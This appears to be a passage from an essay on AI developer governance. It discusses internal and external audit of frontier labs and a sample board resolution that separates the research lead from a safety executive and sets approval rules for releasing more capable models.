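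Internal auditors could check whether the company follows its own approval process. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, partly because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that internal audit could receive whistleblowers' reports, but warns that the audit function slows work down and that senior managers can gain control of it. The auditors should therefore report to the independent directors.

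The company also needs an outside audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. But only the highest level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

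The board's decision could read:

1. The company will separate the roles. The co-founder continues to run research and may stop any release.
2. Within 90 days, the independent directors appoint a safety executive who has no research or product duties and whose pay does not depend on releases or the share price.
3. Until then, the company releases no model with greater dangerous abilities than its current ones unless a committee of independent directors approves, after an outside review.
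4. After the appointment, both executives must approve each such release. If they disagree, the release waits until the committee has read both arguments and decided.
5. The co-founder may approve minor updates alone if tests show no increase in dangerous abilities. Internal auditors check a sample of these every quarter.
6. An outside auditor examines the whole arrangement within a year, and again after any change in either executive's duties.

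The company should have separated the roles earlier. It could have done so once it could afford a second qualified person, probably when it had a few hundred staff. It should have done so once the co-founder had a conflict of interest from approving models whose training they directed. The condition on risk is stricter and applies at any size. Even a laboratory with 30 staff should separate the roles before it releases a model if its tests can't clearly rule out that the model could give serious help with a biological weapon. If it can't afford a second executive, it should have an outside expert who can refuse the release.
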